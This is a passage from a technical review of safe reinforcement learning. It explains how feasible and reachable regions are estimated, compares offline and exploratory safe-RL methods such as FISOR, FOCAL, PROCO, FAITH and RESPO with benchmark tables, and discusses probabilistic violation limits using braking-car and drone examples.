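The control tasks were following a car at a set distance, keeping a lane, balancing a pendulum and flying a drone in a circle. Yang and colleagues started episodes from a grid of feasible states and averaged the results over three training runs. Each entry below lists the percentage of episodes with a violation, then the return. A return of 0 matches a predictive controller with a long horizon, and −1 matches a random policy. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) enforces an approximate cost budget at every small policy update, and the two Lagrangian methods use a single multiplier.

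| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0; −0.01 | 0; −0.25 | 0; −0.10 | 0; −0.03 |
| CPO | 4.17; 0.17 | 100; −17.56 | 0; −0.04 | 0; −0.06 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0; −0.20 | 0; −0.22 | 0; −0.59 | 8.89; −5.81 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.78; −1.54 | 8.70; −0.36 | 2.90; −0.62 | 100; −94.34 |
| SAC with a barrier | 4.17; −0.07 | 0; −3.84 | 8.70; −1.34 | 31.11; −28.43 |

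Feasible policy iteration was the only method with no violations on any of the four tasks. Among violation-free methods, it had the best return in car following and drone flight, while SAC-Lagrangian was slightly ahead in lane keeping and CPO on the pendulum. The barriers were hand-designed, so their failures reflect those particular formulas more than barriers in general. The violation rates are consistent with test grids of only 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states, so the tests could easily have missed a few dangerous states.

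On the navigation tasks, the method had near-zero violations and a return comparable to or higher than the other methods'. But in the later tests of the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, the method was too cautious on harder navigation tasks. Plots of the four control tasks showed the region growing during training and approaching the maximum, as the theory predicts for exact updates.

### Leaving out states that never reach the goal

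Many feasible states are of no use to a robot with a destination, because the policy stays safe there without ever arriving. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, narrowed the region to states from which the policy reaches the goal before any violation. Converted to the signs used here, their function is

- −γᴺ if the policy reaches the goal first, after N steps
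- γᴺ if it violates the constraint first, after N steps
- 0 if it never does either.

With g(x) = 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the one-step equation is F(x) = c(x) − g(x) + (1 − c(x))(1 − g(x))γF(x′), which is a contraction. The policy maximises reward while keeping F(x′) < 0 inside the set where F < 0, and minimises F outside it. F does not include anything that happens after the goal is reached, so it does not rule out later violations.

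The proof that the region never shrinks needs the extra assumption that improving the reward never delays arrival at the goal. Suppose a robot can move between two cells, A and B, with a charger on the far side of B. The old policy goes from A to B and then to the charger. Moving back from B to A satisfies F(x′) < 0, since the old policy would still reach the charger from A. If that move earns enough reward, the new policy moves back and forth between the cells for ever without reaching the charger, so both cells drop out of the region. Ordinary feasible policy iteration doesn't have this problem because it only requires the policy to stay inside the region for ever.

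In car following, the plotted region first appeared after 5,000 training iterations, compared with 75,000 for feasible policy iteration. In drone flight, the figures were 5,000 and 150,000. Part of the difference may come from how the plots define the region, since a network with signed outputs can have a zero line from the start, whereas a sigmoid output must first fall below a small threshold.

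Qin and colleagues report that training on the four Safety Gym tasks converged in 2,000 to 8,600 seconds, about 2.4 to 3.1 times as fast as feasible policy iteration, with near-zero violations. The benefit depends on having a clear goal. Car following has none, so they defined one by hand as a small range around the desired distance and speed. They note that performance depends on how well the designer chooses this range.

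### Safe actions on both sides of an obstacle

The rule for states inside the region assumes that the policy can represent the best safe action. Neural policies often draw their actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. This distribution fits poorly when a robot can pass a tree on either side, because the average of the two safe actions is unsafe. A policy that settles on one route early may also miss a better one.

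Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, therefore used a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. Different random starts can end in different actions, so one policy can keep both routes. The direction of refinement depends on the state:

- If the state seems feasible and the action seems safe, the refinement raises the reward value Q.
- If the state seems infeasible, the refinement lowers G, here the reachability value.

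Unlike feasible policy iteration, the method uses an estimate of the maximum feasible region instead of the current policy's region. To test a state, it takes one action from the policy, adds random variations of it, and checks whether the lowest G among these actions is at most zero. For a given G, this test is conservative because missing the best action can only make a state look less safe. In a drone test, increasing the number of candidate actions from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but made the drone less accurate.

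Errors in G can still make an unsafe state look safe. Li and colleagues prove that if G is never wrong by more than ε, a threshold of −ε instead of zero prevents this. They kept the threshold at zero in their experiments and acknowledge that it is generally hard to know when such a bound holds.

In three flight tasks, the method had the lowest tracking error for a planar drone, the lowest final distance from the target for a nine-state drone, and the highest stabilisation rate for a simulated F-16. Its predictions that a state was safe were also the most reliable for the nine-state drone and the F-16. For the planar drone, which repeatedly flew close to its height limits, Ganai and colleagues' method predicted safe states more accurately and identified more of them.

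Li and colleagues also trained each method five times on two Safety-Gymnasium robots with speed limits. The table gives the average return and the average number of steps over the limit per episode.

| Method | Swimmer: return | Swimmer: steps over limit | Half-cheetah: return | Half-cheetah: steps over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
| Ganai and colleagues' method | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
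| Yu and colleagues' reachability method | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| Multiplier on expected cost | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| Multiplier with a diffusion policy | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |

Safe Score Matching had the fewest violations on both tasks, but the split between regions may not be the only reason. In a separate navigation test without the split, a diffusion policy earned more reward at lower constraint cost than a policy with a single peak. The multiplier method with a diffusion policy still broke the half-cheetah's speed limit in 42 steps per episode, so a flexible policy alone does not produce the low violation counts.

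### One network with two objectives

A neural policy shares its parameters across states, so an update that raises reward inside the region can worsen actions outside it, and vice versa. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance (2026)* also warns that training a policy jointly with its reward and safety values can be unstable.

One remedy is to give the two objectives to different networks. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a task policy on reward alone and a second network, the filter, to correct its actions. For a proposed action u₀, the filter looks for the action u that minimises

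‖u − u₀‖² + λ max{G(x, u) + δ, 0},

where G is a learned reachability value, δ is a safety margin and λ is a large weight. If u₀ is safe, the filter should leave it alone. If u₀ is unsafe but a safe action exists, a large λ pushes the filter towards the nearest safe one. If no action is safe, the second term is positive everywhere and the filter mainly minimises the worst violation. With exact minimisation, its G is within D²/λ of the lowest possible, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For actions between −1 and 1, λ = 400 brings it within 0.01. The filter thus applies the same two rules as feasible policy iteration without an explicit switch at the boundary.

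The task policy learns with the filter in place, so it adapts to its corrections. With a perfect filter, the best task policy earns as much reward from every feasible state as any safe policy could, but a learned filter doesn't guarantee this.

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a point with limited acceleration that had to stay between −1 and 1 but earned more reward outside that range. FAITH was safe from every feasible start, and its return of −220.6 was close to the optimal controller's −219.4. From infeasible starts, its worst violation matched the optimum. When the task policy trained without the filter, the return fell to −230.5 and safety to 97.5%. With the weight λ at a quarter of its usual maximum, almost no run was safe.

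The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of protected areas. With FAITH, the robot was safe in 99.95% of walking runs and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. The most cautious barrier filters were equally safe but earned less. When the robot was pushed at the start, FAITH was safe in 85.45% of runs, compared with 84.52% for the best barrier filter. It kept the robot safe by letting it fall away from the protected area, which lowered the return from about 115 to 80. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real robot but did not measure its safety there. The tests show that the two rules can work on a high-dimensional system, but not whether a separate filter is better than splitting the policy's own objective, because they did not include feasible policy iteration.

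The other remedy keeps one policy network and changes the direction of each update. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) compute one direction that raises reward and one that lowers risk, both averaged over starting states. Their risk measure extends the constraint decay function by replacing the yes-or-no violation signal c with a value between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the violation.

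When the two directions conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other, then adds the results with positive weights. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the reward direction is (1, 0) and the risk-reducing direction is (−1, 1). Their plain sum, (0, 1), leaves reward unchanged to first order. Removing the opposing parts gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which the paper's weights combine into about (0.29, 0.71), improving both objectives. If the directions are almost exactly opposite, the algorithm follows only the one that lowers risk.

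Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, smooth objectives and small enough steps, every such combined update raises the average return and lowers the average risk. The region can still shrink. If half the starting states improve from F = 0.4 to 0.1 while the other half worsen from 0 to 0.1, the average falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the second half have left the region. Feasible policy iteration prevents any state from leaving the region, but only with exact updates.

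In a braking task, the method avoided collisions from all 15 test states, with an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also avoided collisions, but its cost was 39.44% above the optimum. Hao and colleagues also compared the method with feasible region iteration, the algorithm described earlier that produced labels for barrier learning, on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each entry gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, followed by the return, averaged over five training runs.

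| Robot | Cone-constrained update | Feasible region iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.91; 23.72 | 4.78; 18.09 |
| Car | 0.48; 28.61 | 6.56; 30.71 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.30; 25.06 | 8.29; 10.06 |
| Racecar | 4.49; 13.86 | 83.55; 25.86 |

The two methods also use different underlying learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the region split. The racecar result still shows that a region-based method can fail badly when networks replace tables. The method earned the highest return of any constrained method on that task but violated the constraint in most episodes. A greatly overestimated region would produce this pattern, because the policy would pursue reward in states where it should be trying to recover.

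## Estimating the region from limited data

The easiest way to locate the boundary of a feasible region is to cross it. If a car brakes fully from 5.2 m at 10 m/s and still passes the line, the run proves that no policy could have stopped it in time. A run that never comes within 20 m of the obstacle gives little information about where the boundary lies. Outside a simulator, each crossing may be a real collision, so engineers avoid collecting the most informative data. They can instead learn from a fixed set of recordings, or start in a small region known to be safe and explore outwards.

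### Learning from recorded actions only

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded transitions without new trials, so training is harmless but the learner cannot test its estimates. This is a problem for the optimal reachability equation, which takes a minimum over all actions at the next state. If the recordings contain only gentle braking, the network for G(x, u) has to extrapolate to estimate the value of hard braking. The minimum tends to select the action with the most over-optimistic estimate, and repeated updates pass this error back to earlier states, so the estimated region can become too large.

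Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, proposed a method called FISOR that avoids the guess. It trains a second network, F(x), on recorded actions by minimising the average of

|τ − 1(e > 0)| e², where e = G(x, u) − F(x).

Here 1(e > 0) equals 1 when e is positive and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, the squared error has weight 0.1 where G is above F and 0.9 where G is below F. This pulls F, now called an expectile, towards the lowest values of G among the recorded actions. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, with G = −1 and G = 1, ordinary regression gives F = 0, while this loss gives F = −0.8.

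The network for G is trained by ordinary regression. Its targets come from the equation that discounts towards the present margin, with F(x′) replacing the minimum over actions. Neither loss requires evaluating actions that are missing from the data.

The result estimates the largest region that the recorded actions can achieve. If the drivers never braked harder than half strength, the region at 10 m/s starts at 10.5 m instead of 5.5 m. The method can also combine parts of different runs. Suppose one driver coasts from 8 m to 7 m at 10 m/s and then crashes, while another brakes fully from 7 m and stops in time. The state at 8 m then counts as feasible, even though the only run through it ended in a crash.

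A safe action that is rare in the data can still be missed. In the example with values of −1 and 1, F rises to 0 when the safe action makes up 10% of the records, and the state counts as infeasible if the share is any lower.

### Different weights inside and outside the region

FISOR then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each a weight:

- inside the region, if G(x, u) ≤ 0: exp(α₁[Q(x, u) − V(x)])
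- inside the region, if G(x, u) > 0: zero
- outside the region: exp(−α₂[G(x, u) − F(x)])

The constants α₁ and α₂ are positive. Q and V are reward values, which the program learns with the expectile loss mirrored to favour high values. The policy imitates the most rewarding safe actions inside the region and the least dangerous actions outside it. Feasible policy iteration uses the same split, but here the region does not depend on the policy being trained. The program can therefore learn the region, the reward values and the policy separately, so errors in one do not feed back into the others.

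The policy is a diffusion model. When it runs, it proposes 16 actions and the program takes the one with the lowest G.

A drawback of this separation is that Q is trained without regard to safety. Its value for an action may therefore include later rewards that can be reached only through dangerous actions, which the weights rule out. The "hard mask" that Rao and colleagues tested works in a similar way, and it earned less than the best safe policy.

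### The 2024 benchmark results

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from DSRL, a public collection of recorded robot and driving data that includes violations. They ran 20 episodes for each of three training runs. Each table entry gives the average return, then the average cost. A cost of 1 equals the limit per episode, which was 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive (driving) |
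|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.35; 6.05 | 0.72; 10.58 | 0.40; 3.21 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.50; 4.31 | 0.63; 2.09 | 0.25; 1.45 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-learning | 0.02; 10.58 | 0.32; 5.28 | −0.06; 0.24 |
| FISOR | 0.30; 0.35 | 0.39; 0.10 | 0.36; 0.25 |

The Constrained Decision Transformer predicts actions from a target return and a target cost, while Constraints Penalized Q-learning treats unrecorded actions as unsafe. Of the seven methods tested, only FISOR stayed within the limit on every task. It also usually had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit on a given task.

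FISOR is trained to satisfy a hard constraint, but the benchmark only checks whether cost stays within a budget, so FISOR can meet the limit and still violate the constraint. On one car-pushing task, its score of 0.89 corresponds to a cost of 8.9 per episode.

Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When they replaced the reachability function with the cost value function, the return on a car-running task fell from 0.73 to −0.33. The cost value is never negative, so small errors made many feasible states look infeasible. When they gave all actions outside the region a weight of zero, the policy did not learn to recover, and the cost on one car navigation task rose from 0.33 to 5.46. Replacing the diffusion model with a normal distribution raised the cost on that task to 2.82.

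### Following the slope instead of the weights

Exponential weights magnify errors in advantage estimates. With α₁ = 3, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20, so a few bad estimates can dominate training. Implementations usually cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap count equally.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents a method, FOCAL, that learns the region in almost the same way but trains the policy differently. For a recorded action u, the policy produces a nearby action û that minimises

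- inside the region: ‖û − u‖² − λ₁Q(x, û)
- outside the region: ‖û − u‖² + λ₂G(x, û)

The first term keeps û close to the data, and the second moves it towards higher reward or lower danger. In feasible states, training skips recorded actions that seem unsafe. The loss inside the region contains no safety term, so û could still drift across the boundary. The paper bounds this drift for the training target, but the bound does not cover the actions the policy takes when it runs.

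FOCAL therefore adds two precautions. Its policy turns a random input into an action in one pass, and the first precaution is to shrink the spread of that input as F approaches zero, so that proposals near the boundary stay close to the most typical actions. The second is to discard proposals with G > 0 and pick the most rewarding of the rest. If every proposal has G > 0, the program picks the one with the lowest G.

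Like FISOR, FOCAL handles yes-or-no costs by setting h to −1 at safe states and 25 at violations. The large penalty counteracts the bias from discounting, so at γ = 0.99 a violation up to 324 steps away still gives a positive value. But the large penalty also makes the expectile more conservative. At τ = 0.9, if one recorded action has G = −1 and another has G = 25, the safe action must make up about 74% of the records before the state counts as feasible.

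On 26 DSRL tasks, FOCAL also stayed within every cost limit. Its average return was 0.47 on Safety-Gymnasium and 0.54 on Bullet-Safety-Gym, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for FISOR. On the driving tasks, the returns were almost equal (0.35 and 0.36), but FOCAL's cost was 0.70 and FISOR's was 0.25. The task list differed slightly from the 2024 one because new walking and hopping tasks replaced two car-pushing tasks. FISOR had come close to its cost limit on one of the tasks that were replaced. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of the walking task, while FISOR's diffusion model took about 18 seconds.

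### Recordings without violations

FISOR and FOCAL both need data that includes constraint violations. Suppose a safety driver always takes over before a crash, and the recording stops at the takeover. The data may include a car 4 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, a state that satisfies the constraint even though the car cannot stop in time. If h = −1 at every recorded state, then F = −1 everywhere solves the equation, and every state looks feasible, including this one.

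Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill this gap with simulated violations. Their method, PROCO, has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule, and writes a cost function that is stricter than the rule. For the car, it might count any distance below 1 m as a violation.
2. The program tests this function on up to 100 known violations, all of which it must catch. It must also flag a share of the safe data that lies within a chosen range. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.
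3. A set of neural networks learns the dynamics from the recordings. The program simulates short runs from recorded states, with noise added to the actions, and keeps the runs that end in a violation.
4. The program learns the region from both the recorded and the simulated data. For simulated steps, it uses the worst next state that any of the networks predicts.

With the stricter cost function, the simulated violation occurs fewer steps after the state that leads to it, so errors in the learned dynamics have less time to accumulate. Xue and colleagues still train the reward values and the policy only on the original recordings. When they also used all the simulated data for these, safety stayed high but the return fell considerably.

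They tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing every violation from the training data. They added it to FISOR and two other offline methods, CAPS and LSPC. A cost of 1 is again the limit.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 0.50 | 10.70 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
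| CAPS with PROCO | 12 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 of 17 | 0.19 | 1.44 |

When its data contained no violations, FISOR was less safe than plain imitation, which had an average cost of 4.44. It marked every state as feasible, so it optimized only for reward. PROCO restored most of the safety but lost much of the return. On one car navigation task, the return fell from 0.80 to 0.03.

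Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO's region with one that FISOR learned from data with many violations. PROCO's region almost never included a state that FISOR's excluded. PROCO's advantage depends on how rare violations are. When all the original violations were restored to the data, adding PROCO made the policy safer but less rewarding. Longer simulated runs made little difference in tasks with speed limits but reduced safety in navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn. Policies were also less safe when PROCO used DeepSeek R1 as its language model than when it used o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

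Engineers can sometimes record a system close to its limits instead. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, did this for cars that must swerve around a sudden obstacle on a slippery road. A swerve can miss the obstacle and still end in a skid, so they combined two constraint functions, one for the gap to the obstacle and one for the car's stability. Instead of the larger value, they used the smooth approximation

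h = (1/κ) log(exp(κh₁) + exp(κh₂)).

This overestimates the true maximum by at most 0.69/κ, so it is conservative. Its slope depends on both constraints, so the second-worst one still affects learning.

Jiang and colleagues learned the reachability function offline from recordings of a real car driven at its limits. They used it as the cost in a method in which a feedback controller adjusts a single multiplier. In simulations and on a real car, the policy reached its goal more often, steered more smoothly and kept larger safety margins than the baselines.

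### Exploring a feasible zone

A system that learns while operating needs a stronger guarantee, because every trial must be safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang and colleagues represent incomplete knowledge with an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The set only has to contain the true next state.

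A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state of each pair also appears with at least one action. A system that takes only actions from the zone can therefore keep satisfying the constraint forever, whichever of the possible models is true. The zone contains pairs rather than states alone because a state near the boundary may have one safe action and several unsafe ones.

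Suppose we know only that full braking lowers the car's speed by between 0.5 and 1 m/s per step. In the worst case, the car needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the largest feasible zone at that speed starts at that distance. The program can compute this zone with the optimal constraint decay equation by taking the worst possible next state at each step.

The car can now brake fully at 10.5 m and observe that its speed falls to 9 m/s. But enlarging the zone requires knowledge about states outside it, such as 10.4 m, where the car may not yet go. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside it. They therefore assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the next states of two state-action pairs are at most L times as far apart as the pairs themselves.

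With L = 1.06, braking fully at 10.4 m must give a next state within 0.106 of the observed one, if we treat metres and metres per second as equal units. Since the next distance already differs by 0.1 m (9.4 m instead of 9.5 m), the next speed can be at most about 9.04 m/s, down from the previous worst case of 9.5 m/s. A car at 9.4 m and 9.04 m/s can stop in time even with weak brakes afterwards, so we can add full braking at 10.4 m to the zone.

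The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current uncertain model.
2. Observe every pair in that zone, then remove each possible next state that contradicts the observations or the continuity assumption.

Removing possibilities never makes a safe pair unsafe, so the zone never shrinks. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow. This zone may still be smaller than the true maximum, because no data the system can safely collect would resolve the remaining uncertainty.

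Checking exactly which next states are impossible amounts to searching for large cliques in a graph, a problem with no known fast algorithm. Yang and colleagues use a simpler test that compares two pairs at a time. This test never removes the true next state as long as L is large enough, but it can leave impossible ones in the model, which can make the zone smaller than necessary.

### How far the zone expands

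Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated systems with grids of states. There were no violations.

| System | State variables | Rounds | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 10 | 96% |

The results depended sharply on L. For the double integrator, where the true value is 1.73, exploration found the whole zone at L = 1.90 but only 1% of it at L = 2. For the pendulum, raising L from 3 to 4 reduced the share found from 52% to 9%. Setting L too high is safe but can stop exploration almost immediately. If L is too low, the method can rule out the true next state, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Yang and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering L until exploration succeeds. But success does not show that L is still above the true value, so this procedure needs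 separate evidence about the dynamics.

Exploration also needs a starting zone. In the double integrator and pendulum tests, the program started with the exact dynamics near the resting point. Without them, it found only 0.04% of the double integrator's zone. The running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so the present version suits only small grids. The method also assumes that the system can start in any state of the zone.

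Earlier work on safe exploration often used Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and a measure of uncertainty at every point, with uncertainty growing further from the data. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) modelled an unknown constraint function this way and visited new states only when they were confident enough that those states were safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) modelled the dynamics and used a Lyapunov function to certify a growing safe region. Fisac and colleagues combined a Gaussian process with a reachability function.

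These methods also learn about unvisited states from nearby data, but their safety depends on statistical confidence, whereas a feasible zone is safe in every case the uncertain model allows. Yang and colleagues say that the earlier methods enlarged the safe region in practice without establishing how large it could become. Their equilibrium determines that limit for a given starting model and value of L.

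### When nobody knows which problems have a solution

In a simulator, crashes are harmless, but the learner still has to choose which situations to practise. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes each task by parameters that fix its starting state, dynamics and failure states. For a car following another, the parameters might be the initial difference in speed and the maximum braking, which depends on the weather. The aim is to find the largest set of parameter values for which safety is possible, and a policy that is safe for all of them.

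Choosing parameters at random gives the policy little practice on rare, difficult cases. Always choosing the worst case is no better if no policy can solve it. For example, every policy crashes on sheet ice at high speed, so training on that case cannot distinguish better policies from worse ones. Training therefore has to concentrate on difficult cases that some policy can solve.

If outcomes are deterministic, one safe run proves that the parameters are feasible, but a failed run shows only that the current policy failed. For example, from 8 m at 10 m/s, half braking fails but full braking succeeds. Labelling every failure as infeasible would exclude feasible cases that the policy could still learn to handle.

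So and colleagues therefore train a classifier on two sources of data. A share α of the examples comes from a list of parameters that some earlier policy has solved, all labelled feasible. The rest come from the current policy's runs, labelled by their outcome. If both sources contain a solved parameter equally often, the ideal output for it is

α + (1 − α)p,

where p is the current policy's chance of staying safe. At α = 0.9, the output is at least 0.9 even if the current policy has forgotten how to solve the case. For infeasible parameters, no example ever has the label "feasible", so the ideal output is zero. A trained network only approximates these outputs, so it can still accept an infeasible case that resembles a solved one.

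The classifier cannot distinguish parameters that are impossible to solve from those that no policy has solved yet. The method, feasibility-guided exploration, therefore keeps training the policy on parameters that the classifier rejects. It mixes these with random parameters and previously solved ones on which the current policy is likely to fail. Each new success adds to the list of solved parameters and improves the classifier.

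In one test, a one-legged hopping robot could start above a small gap between two platforms. The program soon solved the starts on flat ground and stopped drawing extra practice cases from there. Midway through training, a third of all cases came from the gap. The robot eventually learned to recover from it, which it never did under a competing method that chose cases by a different rule. Across their simulated tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult starting conditions than the best earlier method. In a driving task, leaving out the rejected cases greatly reduced coverage, and in a simpler test, leaving out the previously solved cases made training unstable.

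These comparisons count a parameter as feasible only if at least one of the tested methods solved it. Parameters that no method solved are excluded, so a high safety rate does not show that the policy covers the whole feasible set. The approach also assumes that runs are deterministic, because otherwise a single safe run could be luck.

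## Random outcomes and violation budgets

When the next state depends partly on chance, the same policy can be safe in one run and fail in the next. If a region includes only states with no risk of violation, it may be empty. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.001 chance that a gust will push a hovering drone past its height limit, whatever the drone does. Its chance of staying within the limit for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and over an endless run the chance is zero. Every policy therefore leads to a violation from every state, so the maximum feasible region is empty.

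The braking car still has a small region because it eventually stops. Suppose the tyres randomly lose grip in 0.1% of steps, and the car keeps its speed during those steps. A long enough series of skids carries a moving car over the line from any distance, so the strict region contains only stationary cars. Yet full braking fails in only about 1% of runs that start 5.5 m from the line at 10 m/s. The strict definition puts this state in the same class as one from which every run ends in a crash.

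### Limiting the probability of a violation

The usual remedy is to accept a small risk ε. Let p(x) be the probability that a policy ever violates the constraint from x. Its probabilistic feasible region is the set of states where p(x) ≤ ε. For the skidding car at 10 m/s under full braking, the risk depends on the starting distance:

| Starting distance | Chance of ever crossing the line |
|---|---|
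| 5.4 m | 100% |
| 5.5 m | 1.0% |
| 6.0 m | 0.5% |
| 6.5 m | 0.003% |

From 6.5 m the car can recover from any single skid. A limit of 1% leaves the boundary at 5.5 m, where it was without skids, and a limit of 0.1% moves it to 6.5 m.

With c(x) equal to 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, the probability satisfies a one-step equation, where E is the average over next states:

- fixed policy: p(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) E[p(x′)]
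- optimal: p*(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) min over u of E[p*(x′)]

This is the constraint decay equation with γ = 1. As before, it is not a contraction and has false solutions, such as p = 1 everywhere. The true probability is the smallest nonnegative solution.

Unlike a strict feasible region, the set where p(x) ≤ ε is not invariant. If the car at 5.5 m skids on its first step, it ends up 4.5 m away, still moving at 10 m/s, and a crash is certain. Such jumps in risk must be rare, because p at a safe state is the average of p at the next states. From a state with a risk of 1%, the chance of ever reaching a state with a risk of 10% or more is at most one in ten.

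A finite horizon also gives a usable region. The hovering drone has a 9.5% chance of a violation in the next 100 steps, so it meets a 10% limit over that period. However, the horizon must shrink by one with each step, because a controller that checks a full 100 steps ahead at every step will pass the check at every safe state and still violate the constraint eventually.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, criticise two common shortcuts for bounding risk over long runs. Boole's inequality bounds the chance of any violation by adding up the chances at each step, which can count one failure many times. A car that stops past the line violates the constraint at every later step, so over an endless run the sum is infinite even if the true risk is 1%. A stochastic barrier function may rise only by a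 limited amount per step on average, and the chance of staying safe that it guarantees typically falls linearly with the horizon. For the drone, a linear bound that loses 0.001 per step guarantees nothing after 1,000 steps, when the true chance of survival is still 37%.

### What a safety critic estimates

Learning algorithms work better with a contraction, so safety critics usually put the discount factor back. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic to satisfy

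G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ E[G(x′, u′)].

They call the result a "cumulative discounted probability of failure", but also describe it as the true probability of failing. As with the constraint decay function, its exact value is the average of γᴺ, which is the true probability only at γ = 1. For smaller γ, it is the probability that a violation comes before a random deadline, which has a 1 − γ chance of arriving at each step. At γ = 0.99, the deadline comes after about 100 steps on average.

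For the hovering drone, whose true probability of violation is 1, an exact critic gives:

| γ | Critic's value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 |

A threshold of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 would therefore accept a drone that is certain to fail, though it does limit the chance of an early violation. If the exact value is at most 0.1, the chance of a violation within 100 steps is at most 0.1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or 27%. Beyond 229 steps, the bound exceeds 100%.

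Srinivasan and colleagues first train the critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. On a new task, the robot rejects every sampled action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and if none passes, it takes the least risky one. The critic estimates risk under this filtered policy. If it learned from unfiltered behaviour, it could rate a cautious action as dangerous because of the reckless actions that followed.

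The filter provably keeps the discounted probability below the threshold while the robot learns the new task, provided that the critic is exact and the earlier training data cover everything the robot encounters. The proof also assumes that any transition into failure is either impossible or more likely than the threshold. The drone's gusts violate this last assumption for every threshold of 0.001 or more.

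In simulation, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s practised walking at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time with the filter and about three times as often without it. In a task where a robot hand turned a cube, the filter reduced drops but also lowered performance. A higher threshold allowed more risk. In a navigation task with random motion, the program took a long way round two lava pits at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the narrow bridge between them at 0.2.

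*Recovery RL* uses the same kind of critic but trains two policies. A task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's value for the proposed action exceeds the threshold. The program records the outcome under the action the task policy proposed, not the one the robot carried out, so the task policy learns that a dangerous proposal leads to a recovery. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

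*Recovery RL* compares methods by their ratio of task successes to violations during training. It reports ratios 2 to 20 times those of the next best method in six simulated settings, and about three times as high on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not escape it.

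Raising γ brings the critic's estimate closer to the true probability. In the navigation tests, a higher γ also gave earlier warning near obstacles, but too high a value spread the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

### RESPO: weighting reward by risk

Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, uses the probability of ever violating the constraint, written p(x) above, to decide how much reward should count in each state. They call this probability the reachability estimation function, φ(x), and write its equation as φ(x) = max{c(x), E[φ(x′)]}, which is equivalent to the equation for p(x) because c is either 0 or 1.

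Let C(x) be the discounted sum of violation sizes, and let φ* be the violation probability under the policy with the lowest C. RESPO maximises the average of

(1 − φ*(x)) V(x) − φ*(x) C(x),

and also requires C(x) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(x). Without randomness, φ* is 0 or 1. Where it is 0, the policy maximises reward and must never violate the constraint. Where it is 1, the policy only minimises C.

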